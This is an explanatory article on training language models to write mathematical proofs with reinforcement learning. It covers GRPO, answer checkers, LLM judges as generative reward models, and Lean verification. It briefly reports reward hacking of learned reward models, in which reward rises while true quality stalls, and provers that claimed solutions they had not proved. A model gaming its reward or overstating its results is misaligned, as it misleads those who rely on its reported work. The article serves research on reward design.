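# Reinforcement learning on free-form mathematical proofs, with generative reward models as judges

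## Rewards, proofs and judges in language-model training

Reinforcement learning on free-form mathematical proofs trains a language model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The model attempts a problem several times, each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a problem has a numerical answer, a few lines of code can score an attempt by comparing its answer with the correct one. A prose proof can't be scored by such a simple comparison, so developers use a second language model that reads the proof, writes an analysis and gives a mark. When that mark serves as the training reward, researchers call the second model a generative reward model. Much of the research on the method is about whether these marks are accurate enough to train on.

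### One training step

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so repeated runs on the same problem usually give different solutions. Training changes the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which determine the probabilities. Reinforcement learning bases these changes on scores for the model's own attempts, while other kinds of training give the model finished solutions to imitate.

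*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run of this kind by the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program scored all 512 answers. The training program then raised the probability of the tokens in the better-scored answers and lowered it for those in the worse-scored ones, and the updated model answered the next batch of questions. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number.

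"Better-scored" needs a point of comparison. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets one by training an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). GRPO drops the additional network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If G attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

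A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when rewards are all-or-nothing and k of G attempts succeed, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √(2 × 6)/8 ≈ 0.433. Each rewarded answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each of the others has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If six answers had succeeded and two had failed, each success would have an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. So a success on a problem the model usually gets wrong has a larger advantage than a success on one it usually gets right.

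If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the group contributes no update because there are no differences to compare. Bay and Yearick give the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of success on one attempt and G is the number of attempts in the group. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight earn identical rewards, nearly all of them because every attempt fails. Across 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, the figure was 44% of groups.

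In the usual form of GRPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so a good idea and a blunder in the same rewarded answer both become more likely. Only comparison across many answers can separate them. The full objective also limits how much one step can change the model's probabilities, and it normally includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. GRPO does not check whether answers are correct, so the rewards have to supply that information.

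### Verifiable rewards

An automatic checker is a program that decides correctness by fixed rules, and a verifiable reward is a reward that such a program computes. The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which adapted an existing training method by using a verification function instead of a learned model to supply the rewards.

A model might be asked for the sum of the first 20 odd numbers, which is 400, and told to put its final answer in a box. A checker compares the contents of the box with 400 and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not, regardless of what else the model wrote. The *DeepSeek-R1* run used this type of reward for mathematics, together with a second reward for following the required format. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against test cases. The developers avoided learned reward models for these tasks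 because they had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large runs, meaning that the reward goes up while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls.

### Proofs and how people mark them

If the question is instead "Prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n²," there is no answer to put in the box, because the problem already states the conclusion. The solver must write a proof, a chain of steps that ends at the statement, in which each step follows from definitions, assumptions or established results. One short proof uses the fact that the k-th odd number, 2k − 1, equals k² − (k − 1)². Adding these differences from k = 1 to k = n cancels every square except n² and 0², so the sum is n².

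That is a free-form proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose. It leaves small steps to the reader, such as expanding (k − 1)² to confirm the first claim, and deciding whether an omission is small enough takes judgment. A formal proof leaves nothing out and is written in a language with exact rules, so a proof assistant, software such as Lean, can test whether every step follows from what came before. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Lean's reliability depends on the kernel, a small trusted program that must check every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, adds that Lean's developers also recommend running several independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. However, a proof assistant can only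 check proofs written in its own formal language, so it cannot score one written in prose.

Research on training models to write proofs borrows heavily from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for pre-university students, where people grade prose proofs under fixed rules. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. Every solution receives a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42. Before the contest, a jury of team leaders approves a marking scheme for each problem. Afterwards, the leaders of a contestant's team and a group of coordinators independently assess each solution against that scheme, then meet to decide the score.

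A marking scheme of this sort, which many papers call a rubric, is specific to its problem. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) prints an example from its training data for a problem about a sequence. The rubric awards one point for a certain inequality, four for showing that the sequence stays bounded and two for showing that it eventually repeats. It also lists claims that earn nothing and caps the total at five for one particular incomplete argument. GRPO can use partial marks without any change, since its formula works on any numbers. A proof worth 5 has a positive advantage in a group that averages 2 and a negative one in a group that averages 6. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser scale, with 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error or a critical gap.

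### Judges and their two kinds of error

In this field, a judge is a language model that reads a solution and grades it, and the prover is the model whose proofs it grades. Many papers call the judge a verifier, which can mislead because the judge produces its grade by generating text and can be wrong in a way that a working proof assistant cannot.

A judge that must either accept or reject can make two kinds of error. It produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong solution, such as this attempt at the problem above: "1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2², 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², and the pattern continues." The equations and the conclusion are true, but the writer has checked only three cases and proved nothing about the rest. The judge produces a false negative when it rejects a correct solution, such as the cancellation proof, perhaps because the writer did not expand a square. The false-positive rate is the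 share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects.

The share of rewarded proofs that are wrong can be much higher than either of the judge's error rates. Suppose a prover writes 1,000 proofs of hard problems and 50 are correct. If the judge rejects 10% of correct proofs and accepts 10% of wrong ones, it rewards 45 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones. About two thirds of the rewarded proofs are then wrong, even though the judge classifies 90% of all the proofs correctly.

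In GRPO, a single mistake of this kind can have a large effect. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong and the judge rejects them all, every advantage is zero. If it accepts one, the mean reward becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.331, so the accepted attempt receives an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1.73 for a correct answer in the earlier example. A single false negative among eight correct proofs receives about −2.65. On hard problems, most attempts are wrong, so false positives have more chances to occur than false negatives.

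On a scale with partial marks, the equivalent of a false positive is a mark that is too high. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report an example in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They entered the 2026 IMO with a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, and official graders gave its proofs 30 points. The system's own judges had given them roughly 32, as did a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards. The whole difference came from two problems for which the official graders awarded one point each. The agreement between the two sets of judges is troubling because it suggests an error that models share, which adding more of them would not remove.

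### From contest answers to open problems

Progress on problems with checkable answers came faster than people in the field expected. In 2021 Alexander Wei, later a researcher at OpenAI, forecast that AI systems would score 30% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by July 2025, and he thought other forecasters were too optimistic. A fairly small model in *DeepSeekMath* had already reached 51.7% by February 2024. According to Shao and colleagues, reinforcement learning on final answers then took language models from poor to near-perfect results on the AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament in only one year, which left little room to measure further progress on those contests.

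At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems in formal languages, scoring 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts had to translate the problems into those languages, and the computation took two to three days. A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported 35 points for a Google model that read the official problems and wrote its proofs in prose within the contest's time limit. IMO coordinators graded those proofs by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general-purpose model, whose proofs were graded by three former IMO medallists instead of the official graders.

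Wei's announcement, reproduced in the discussion thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, attributed the result partly to moving beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards". One participant objected that proofs are not hard to verify, since in principle anyone can translate a proof into a formal language and run a checker. Another replied that the fair comparison is with numerical answers, which a program can check trivially, while olympiad proofs run to pages and take experts far longer to check. Neither company's announcement explained how it had computed rewards for proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, published in November 2025, did explain its method. Its developers trained a judge, used the judge's scores as the prover's reward, and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems.

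By the summer of 2026, AI models had gone beyond gold-medal scores at the IMO. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported the first perfect score by an AI model, from a Chinese social-media company. Attention was already shifting to unsolved problems. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on November 20, and that on the same day Alpöge released a proof, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

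Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper in English. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the theorem in the code exactly matched the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and several independent checkers accepted every step. They also looked forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas to mathematicians. Few proofs are written in a form that a machine can check so completely. Advances in mathematics rest on proofs, not just the final answers that contests like the AIME ask for, so the quality of the reward for prose proofs now directly affects how far training can improve a model's mathematics.

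## Why automatic checks cannot score free-form proofs

The case for using a language model as a judge depends on the claim that no program following fixed rules can reliably separate valid prose proofs from invalid ones. Answer matching, the simplest check, fails on many problems because they have no final answer. At the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof contest for school students, four of the six problems stated a claim and asked for a proof. A fifth asked which of two players wins a game, so a random guess would be right half the time. Only one problem, which asked for all positive integers k that make a certain expression an integer for every n, had an answer that was hard to guess.

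Automatic checks can also fail on problems that do have answers. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated that their automatic scorer could not verify the answers to at least 40% of their approximately 22,000 training problems. One of those answers was the statement that x² + (a − 1)x + 1 ≥ 0 for every real x, which a solver could correctly write in many other ways.

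### Right answers from wrong arguments

Suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of x + 4/x when x is positive. A model writes: "A sum is smallest when its terms are equal. Setting x = 4/x gives x = 2, so the minimum is 4." The answer is correct, because x + 4/x − 4 equals (x − 2)²/x, which is never negative and is zero at x = 2. But the rule in the model's first sentence is false. For x² + 16/x, the rule gives x ≈ 2.52 and a value of about 12.7, although x = 2 gives 12. An answer checker would still give the model's solution full reward because the final answer is correct.

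In early 2025, models were much better at finding answers than at writing proofs. Leading models were close to perfect on the AIME. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven reasoning models the six USAMO problems, starting within hours of their release, and ran each model four times on every problem. Four experts with olympiad backgrounds graded the proofs on the usual scale of 0 to 7, with two graders for each problem. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven averaged 2 points or less, and only one of the 168 solutions from those seven earned full marks. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

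USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so some of this gap reflects difficulty rather than the demand for a proof. The scores are also out of date, since a model has now achieved a perfect IMO result. The more lasting observations are about habits that Petrov and colleagues attributed to training on final answers. Many models put a final answer in a box even when the problem had none. QwQ correctly worked out that every even k satisfies the condition in the problem about k, then boxed only the number 2. Models also tended to check a few small cases and assert that the pattern continues, which is often enough to get a numerical answer but is never a proof. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare models trained in different ways, so it can't rule out other causes.

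*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, compared answers and proofs on the same problems. It collected 5,062 proofs by six models, and 13 experts labeled them correct or incorrect. For 112 contest problems with final answers, the experts judged only solutions whose answer was right. Three leading models had similar accuracy on the answers. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 8%, but it lowered that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%, with a correct proof in just 59.5% of its answers. A reward based on answer matching would have given full marks to every solution that the experts rejected in this comparison.

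Human labels contain errors too. Experts who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, from which Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that a single expert is wrong on about 5% of proofs. Errors at that rate might explain much of Gemini's small loss, but they could not explain o3's. This difference matters for training because answer matching was a fair stand-in for proof quality with Gemini but a poor one with o3, and the answers alone would not have shown this.

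### Many valid proofs, and one fatal step

A program also cannot reliably score a proof by comparing its whole text with a reference proof. Besides the cancellation proof, the claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n² has a proof by induction: if the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Both proofs are valid, but they have almost no text in common. Changing "2n + 1" to "2n − 1" throughout the induction proof makes it wrong but leaves its text nearly identical. A program that measured textual similarity would therefore give a broken copy of the reference a higher score than a valid proof that uses a different method.

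Such differences are common in practice. In the experiment by Petrov and colleagues, nine of the 44 attempts at the USAMO geometry problem were correct, and all nine used long algebraic calculations without the geometric insights that give a shorter solution. A program that compared them with a geometric solution would have found few matching steps. Programmers can handle this kind of variation in short answers by writing rules for which expressions count as equal, but nobody can write such rules for all the valid proofs of a theorem.

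Closeness to a correct proof is also a poor guide because a single bad step can invalidate everything that depends on it. If a proof has 40 steps and each is independently right 98% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. In one proof from the USAMO experiment, Claude 3.7 showed that a quantity must be zero for one index and then treated it as zero for every index. The contradiction meant to finish the proof depended on that leap, so the competent algebra around it was worth little.

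Free-form proofs leave steps out, so a program has no definite list of steps to check. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom of logic or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program could in principle check every step of such a proof, but to his knowledge, no mathematician has ever tried to publish an article whose proofs strictly follow that definition.

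Developers have tried to avoid these problems by changing the task so that a program can score it. According to *ProofVerifier* (2026), some reduced proofs to subproblems that are easier to check, and others had professional mathematicians write problems with checkable endings. The paper reports that such approaches have had trouble covering new areas of mathematics and scaling to the size training needs.

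### Turning theorems into true-or-false questions

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTheorem*, turned theorems into true-or-false questions, whose answers can be checked automatically. They had a language model rewrite 121,000 theorems into variants that either follow from the original or contradict it. If the original theorem concludes that x > 1, for instance, one variant might conclude that x > 0, which must also be true, and another that x < 1, which must be false. This produced 242,000 statements with known truth values. During training, the prover writes an argument about a statement and ends with "proved" or "disproved" in a box. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, apart from some simple checks that block degenerate text.

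The method needs neither a judge nor a formal language, and it scales easily. Zhang and colleagues report that it improved theorem proving more than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate finished proofs. This is plausible because a model that can reliably distinguish true statements from false ones has probably learned some mathematics.

But the reward depends only on the verdict, which is easy to guess because it has two possible values. If a model guesses at random in eight attempts and gets four right, GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, regardless of their arguments. A model can also reject some false variants by testing a single number, which teaches it little about proving the true ones.

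Zhang and colleagues made their tests stricter than the training reward. A model passes a test item only if it gives the right verdict on the original theorem and every one of its variants, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to between 11% and 17% on their three benchmarks. They also evaluate the written reasoning separately. Requiring the same consistency in the training reward would reward guessing less often, but a model could still get every verdict right by using a heuristic that proves nothing.

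### Rewarding the likelihood of a reference proof

Mathematicians have published a great many proofs, and another family of methods uses them without comparing texts directly. The model first writes a chain of thought, meaning the working that comes before a final answer. The training program then computes how probable the model would be, after that working, to write the reference proof word for word. Working that makes the reference proof more predictable earns a higher reward. If x is the problem, c is the chain of thought and a* is the reference proof, the reward in its logarithmic form is

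R(c) = log π(a* | x, c),

where π(a* | x, c) is the probability that the model assigns to a* after x and c.

The logarithm matters a great deal for long texts because the probability of a whole proof is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a proof of 500 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, the product is less than 10⁻⁴⁸, which is effectively zero, but its logarithm is about −112, which training can use. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards of this kind on two families of models. On short answers, all of them roughly matched or slightly outperformed ordinary answer checking. On long proofs, training with plain probabilities made no progress, and only the logarithmic form worked well in every setting.

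On proofs, however, the method only matched supervised fine-tuning. The models' chains of thought shrank early in training and stayed very short, so the method had more or less become imitation of the reference proofs. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues forced the chains to stay long, performance got worse.

Tang and colleagues had earlier reported a better result with a related method called JEPO, which combines a likelihood reward for the chain of thought with direct training on the reference proof. With models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, JEPO raised the likelihood of held-out proofs more than supervised fine-tuning did. Here too, much of the benefit came from imitation, since progress stalled at a worse level without the direct training on reference proofs. Tang and colleagues did not have the trained models write proofs for grading, because such texts are hard to assess even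 for leading models. The experiment therefore does not establish that JEPO made the models better at writing proofs.

A more basic problem with using these rewards for proof writing is that training never scores a proof written by the model. The formula uses only the model's working and a reference proof written by someone else, so a prover could earn a good reward for its working and then write an invalid proof. The method also needs a reference proof for every problem, so it can't be used on open questions.

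### Training a prover in Lean

All of these difficulties disappear if the prover writes its proofs in Lean and the reward depends on whether Lean accepts them. No reference proof is needed, and a correct proof isn't penalized for taking an unfamiliar approach. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) credits DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with demonstrating this kind of training at scale in 2024. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad system, belongs to the same line of work.

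Lean can also give feedback on individual steps of a proof. A Lean proof is usually a series of commands called tactics, each of which simplifies the current goal or splits it into smaller ones, and Lean reports which tactics fail. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses those reports to reward individual tactics. If the whole proof passes, every tactic gets a reward of 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get one value, and the failing tactic and all later ones get another, on the grounds that later steps build on an invalid start. A GRPO-style algorithm then adds this step-level signal to the usual one for the whole proof.

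The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, the prover STP-Lean improved from solving 56.7% to 59.2% of the contest-style problems in the miniF2F benchmark. On ProofNet, a set of textbook problems, it improved from 17.2% to 18.6% with 32 attempts but stayed at about 19% with 64. Still, no prose method can offer a step-by-step reward that comes from exact checking.

*JURY-RL* (2026) uses Lean more sparingly, to train on problems without labeled answers. Rewarding the answer most attempts agree on can reinforce a shared mistake, so the method makes the reward depend on a Lean proof and uses a separate fallback when Lean can't confirm the consensus.

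### Could Lean make judges unnecessary?

One argument against training on a fallible judge is that Lean could check the proofs instead. Lean accepts only valid proofs, barring bugs in its kernel, so a prover that learns to satisfy it learns to write valid proofs. Prose proofs could be translated into Lean and checked there. On this view, the approach is limited only by translation, which AI systems are quickly getting better at.

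Results from 2026 strongly support this objection. Anthropic's Claude produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem, and the Riemann hypothesis had a Lean proof before it had a conventional paper. Axiom Prover leads a Lean-hosted leaderboard of hard problems, with 264 solved. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested automatic translation on research-level theorems and proofs that had no public Lean version to copy. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code produced Lean theorems with the right meaning for 41.9% of the passages on its own and 79.8% with the AIPROVER system.

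Older results are no longer good evidence that models can't write formal proofs in Lean. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a sample of Putnam competition problems in prose, while the best specialized Lean model they considered proved less than 19% of the full set. Even then, they noted that a more elaborate Lean system had reached 50%.

Cost is a more current concern, at least for training. The Fermat formalization took eleven days and six billion tokens of output. AIPROVER costs far less, about $0.32 per attempt on its own and $1.55 with Claude Code, but reinforcement learning can need millions of rewards, and the DeepSeek-R1 run scored about 5.3 million answers. Translating that many proofs would cost about $1.7 million with AIPROVER alone, or $8.3 million with Claude Code, which gives better translations. AIPROVER alone got the meaning right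 for only 36.7% of passages, even with four attempts each. These prices are for research mathematics, and contest proofs are usually shorter. Judges also cost money, and prices tend to fall, so this objection to Lean may not last as long as the others.

Speed could matter as well, because a training step can't finish until its rewards arrive. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses Lean to give students feedback on their proofs. They had to trade some verification quality for speed because commercial systems for research-level translation can be slow.

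Translation also has to add detail, because Lean requires much finer reasoning than people normally write down, as Guo and colleagues point out. When a translated proof fails to compile, the original may be wrong, or the translator may have failed to fill in a step that any mathematician would accept. Giving a reward of 0 in both cases would train the prover to write proofs that are easy to translate, a skill that only partly overlaps with writing correct proofs.

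Translating a proof into Lean also depends on what Lean's libraries contain. A contest proof in elementary algebra can use theorems already in Mathlib. A research proof often depends on definitions that nobody has formalized, and a translator has to build these before it can express the proof. Jana and colleagues report that no model proves more than 20% of the recent research theorems in a small benchmark called ArXivLean. According to an expert review they cite, Claude is good at repairing proofs locally but poor at designing definitions and the interfaces between them. This weakness is worrying because the meaning of a Lean theorem depends on its definitions.

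### Whether the formal statement means the same thing

Lean checks a formal proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind. Suppose someone translating a theorem about positive numbers mistakenly adds the assumption that x is both greater than 1 and less than 0. No number satisfies both conditions, so every conclusion follows from them, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of a useless statement. Most mismatches are subtler, such as a dropped condition or a definition that is slightly too narrow.

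Jana and colleagues note that Lean can confirm that a translation compiles and that its proof has no gaps. Checking whether the formal theorem means the same as the informal one, and whether the formal proof follows the same argument, requires comparing a Lean file with prose. No algorithm can decide these two questions in general, so Jana and colleagues conclude that they require a judge.

Jana and colleagues report that the best agent on ShadowBench, a benchmark of research-level statements, produced formal versions that compiled for 61.8% of the statements, but only 11.2% had the right meaning. Fewer than one in five of the versions that Lean accepted were therefore faithful to the original. A training reward based on compilation alone would have treated the rest as successes. AIPROVER with Claude Code did much better, but on different material, so its figures do not contradict this result.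 They do suggest that a good system can avoid many such errors.

A formal task can differ from the original problem even when people prepare it carefully. The Putnam problems are a known example. Many of them ask contestants to find a value and prove that it is right. A theorem in Lean has to assert something definite, so the usual formal version already includes the answer, and the prover only has to justify it. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore added the answers to the problems they gave to the prose models. That made their comparison fair, but both sets of scores measure an easier task than the one the contestants faced.

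The strongest objection to this argument is that people only need to check each statement once. A team could prepare a library of formal theorems, have experts confirm their meaning, and let a prover attempt each one thousands of times in Lean. The proofs would need no translation, and Lean could check whether each one is correct. This works, and people guarded against mismatches in roughly this way in the most important cases. Mathematicians supplied the target statements for the Fermat proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the theorem in the Riemann proof matched an existing expert formulation.

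The need for expert preparation limits the supply of training problems. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mathesis* that most language-model provers still depend on formal statements written by experts, so they can't work on problems that exist only in ordinary language. They used reinforcement learning to train a model that translates such problems into formal statements, but a person or another system must then check the translations.

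*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao et al., 2026) shows that automatic checking can work well when problems come with a formal translation. It trains models on logic problems whose premises are given in both ordinary language and formal logic. For each step, a solver looks for a way to make the cited premises true and the conclusion false. If it proves that there is none, the step is valid and later steps may rely on it. The method improved answer accuracy on three benchmarks with four base models. However, it relies on the translations that the problems' creators supplied, and ordinary mathematical proofs do not come with them.

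A prepared library also trains a different skill, because it rewards proofs written in Lean rather than good prose proofs. To score prose with Lean, someone must translate every attempt, not just every theorem. A capable translator can silently replace an invalid step with a valid one. If it does, Lean correctly accepts the repaired version, and the prover earns a reward for the flawed original, just as if a judge had missed the mistake. FaithformBench, a benchmark that Jana and colleagues cite, found silent corrections of this kind to be pervasive. Guo and colleagues treat avoiding them as a central requirement for *LeanSide*, since a student whose error the system has repaired learns nothing about it.

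Jana and colleagues faced this problem when they designed the reward for AIPROVER. During training, they could check the meaning of each formal theorem against a correct formalization of the passage. They found no reliable way to check whether the formal proof follows the original argument. The available methods use language models as judges, which they considered too inconsistent and too slow for scoring many attempts at once, so they left that property out of the reward.

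## What a generative reward model is

A generative reward model, or judge, writes an analysis of a proof and then a score. Let x be the problem, y the proof and h any extra material, such as a known solution. The judge samples its text v, which includes both the analysis and the score, from the distribution p(v | x, y, h). A fixed rule turns v into a number r, which is the prover's reward. GRPO then uses r as it would use the output of an answer checker. Because the judge samples its text, the same proof can get different scores on different runs. The score also may not follow from the analysis, since a judge can describe a fatal error and still give a high score.

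In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to check solutions in writing, and used them to pick the best of several solutions rather than to train a prover. When such a model chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Two months later, in *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) used written reasoning to decide which of two answers is better. According to *ConsistRM* (2026), later systems returned to scoring one answer at a time. One of them, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own evaluation rules and a detailed critique before scoring an answer.

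### Other kinds of reward model

A scalar reward model outputs one number and no reasoning. It computes a single internal value z from the problem and the solution, then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

r(x, y) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Developers train a scalar reward model on solutions labeled correct or incorrect, so that its score r approximates the probability that a solution is correct. The model doesn't write out its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues give an example where this matters. In a word problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. The proposed solution gave the total as $8 instead of $16. A scalar model scored it 0.999, while the generative judge recalculated the price, found the mistake and gave an average score of 0.0015. The example is hand-picked, but generative judges also did better than scalar ones across the paper's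 benchmarks.

A pairwise preference model compares two answers. The usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a hidden score and sets the probability that the first is better to

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2-point lead in score means an 88% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Mahan and colleagues replaced this formula with a language model that reads both answers and picks the better one. On a dataset of general requests, an untrained model's accuracy rose from 52% to 68% when it reasoned before choosing. After training, the generative judges and Bradley–Terry models were about equally accurate on data like their training set, at 73–74%, but the generative judges were more accurate on unfamiliar data.

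When two wrong proofs are compared, one still wins, so winning a comparison doesn't show that a proof is correct. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 attempts also takes 120 comparisons, while grading each attempt separately takes only 16 grades.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, say the aim is to catch solutions that reach a correct answer through flawed logic. A judge that reads a whole proof already looks for such flaws, and splitting the work into steps can make it too strict. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B check proofs one step at a time and accept a proof only if every step passed, so wrongly rejecting one valid step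 was enough to reject a correct proof. Compared with judging whole proofs, this raised precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, from 74% to 89%, but lowered recall, the share of correct proofs that are accepted, from 79% to 36%.

### Turning the judge's text into a number

The simplest way to get a score from a language model is to ask whether the solution is correct and take the probability that its next word is "Yes":

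r = p(Yes | x, y, q)

Here q is the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Zhang and colleagues count this as a generative verifier, although it writes no analysis. In their fuller version, the judge writes an analysis v first, and the probability depends on it:

r = p(Yes | x, y, v, q)

The judge can also write a grade that a program extracts, so that r = g(v), where g is the extraction rule. The judge that Qu and colleagues used to train QED-Nano puts a whole number from 0 to 7 between two tags. This method needs only the judge's text, so it also works with commercial models that don't return their probabilities. Dividing the grade by 7 wouldn't change GRPO's advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

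Any of these scores can vary from run to run, so developers often average k independent judgments:

r = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

Zhang and colleagues averaged 32 judgments. If each judgment is a plain yes or no, the mean is the share that accept the proof.

Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote reduces random variation but can't correct a mistake that the judge usually makes. Suppose a judge accepts a certain flawed proof in 30% of its runs. A majority vote of five independent runs accepts it only 16% of the time. If the judge instead accepts the proof in 70% of its runs, the majority accepts it 84% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

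### What the judge may see

In reference-free judging, the judge receives only the problem and the proof, so it must work out whether each step is true without a solution to compare against. Open problems can only be judged this way. A reference solution gives the judge one correct route for comparison, which can expose a missing step but may also mislead the judge about a proof that takes another route. A grading scheme also specifies how many points each part of a solution is worth.

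Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write these marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. During development, the experts' most serious complaint was that many schemes gave credit for merely stating a lemma or formula. The schemes also tended to assign marks to steps of the official solution, whereas a human author might have rewarded a weaker result reached by any method.

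### Marking a partly correct proof

Qu and colleagues print the full scheme for the sequence problem mentioned earlier. Fix a positive whole number c, let a₁ = 1, and let aₙ₊₁ = d(aₙ) + c, where d(m) is the number of divisors of m. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats in a cycle. Consider this attempt:

> Every divisor of m except m itself is at most m/2, so d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1. Hence aₙ₊₁ ≤ aₙ/2 + c + 1. If aₙ ≤ 2c + 2, then aₙ₊₁ ≤ 2c + 2 too. Since a₁ = 1, no term exceeds 2c + 2. Each term determines the next, so once a value repeats, the sequence is periodic.

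Everything in it is true, but it never explains why a value must repeat. The missing reason is that the terms can take at most 2c + 2 different values, so two of the first 2c + 3 must be equal. The scheme's checkpoints give the following marks.

| Checkpoint | Available | Earned |
|---|---|---|
| State or prove d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Combine it with the rule for aₙ₊₁ | 2 | 2 |
| Conclude that the sequence is bounded | 2 | 2 |
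| Show that some value must repeat | 1 | 0 |
| Explain why a repeat makes the sequence periodic | 1 | 1 |
| Total before deductions | 7 | 6 |

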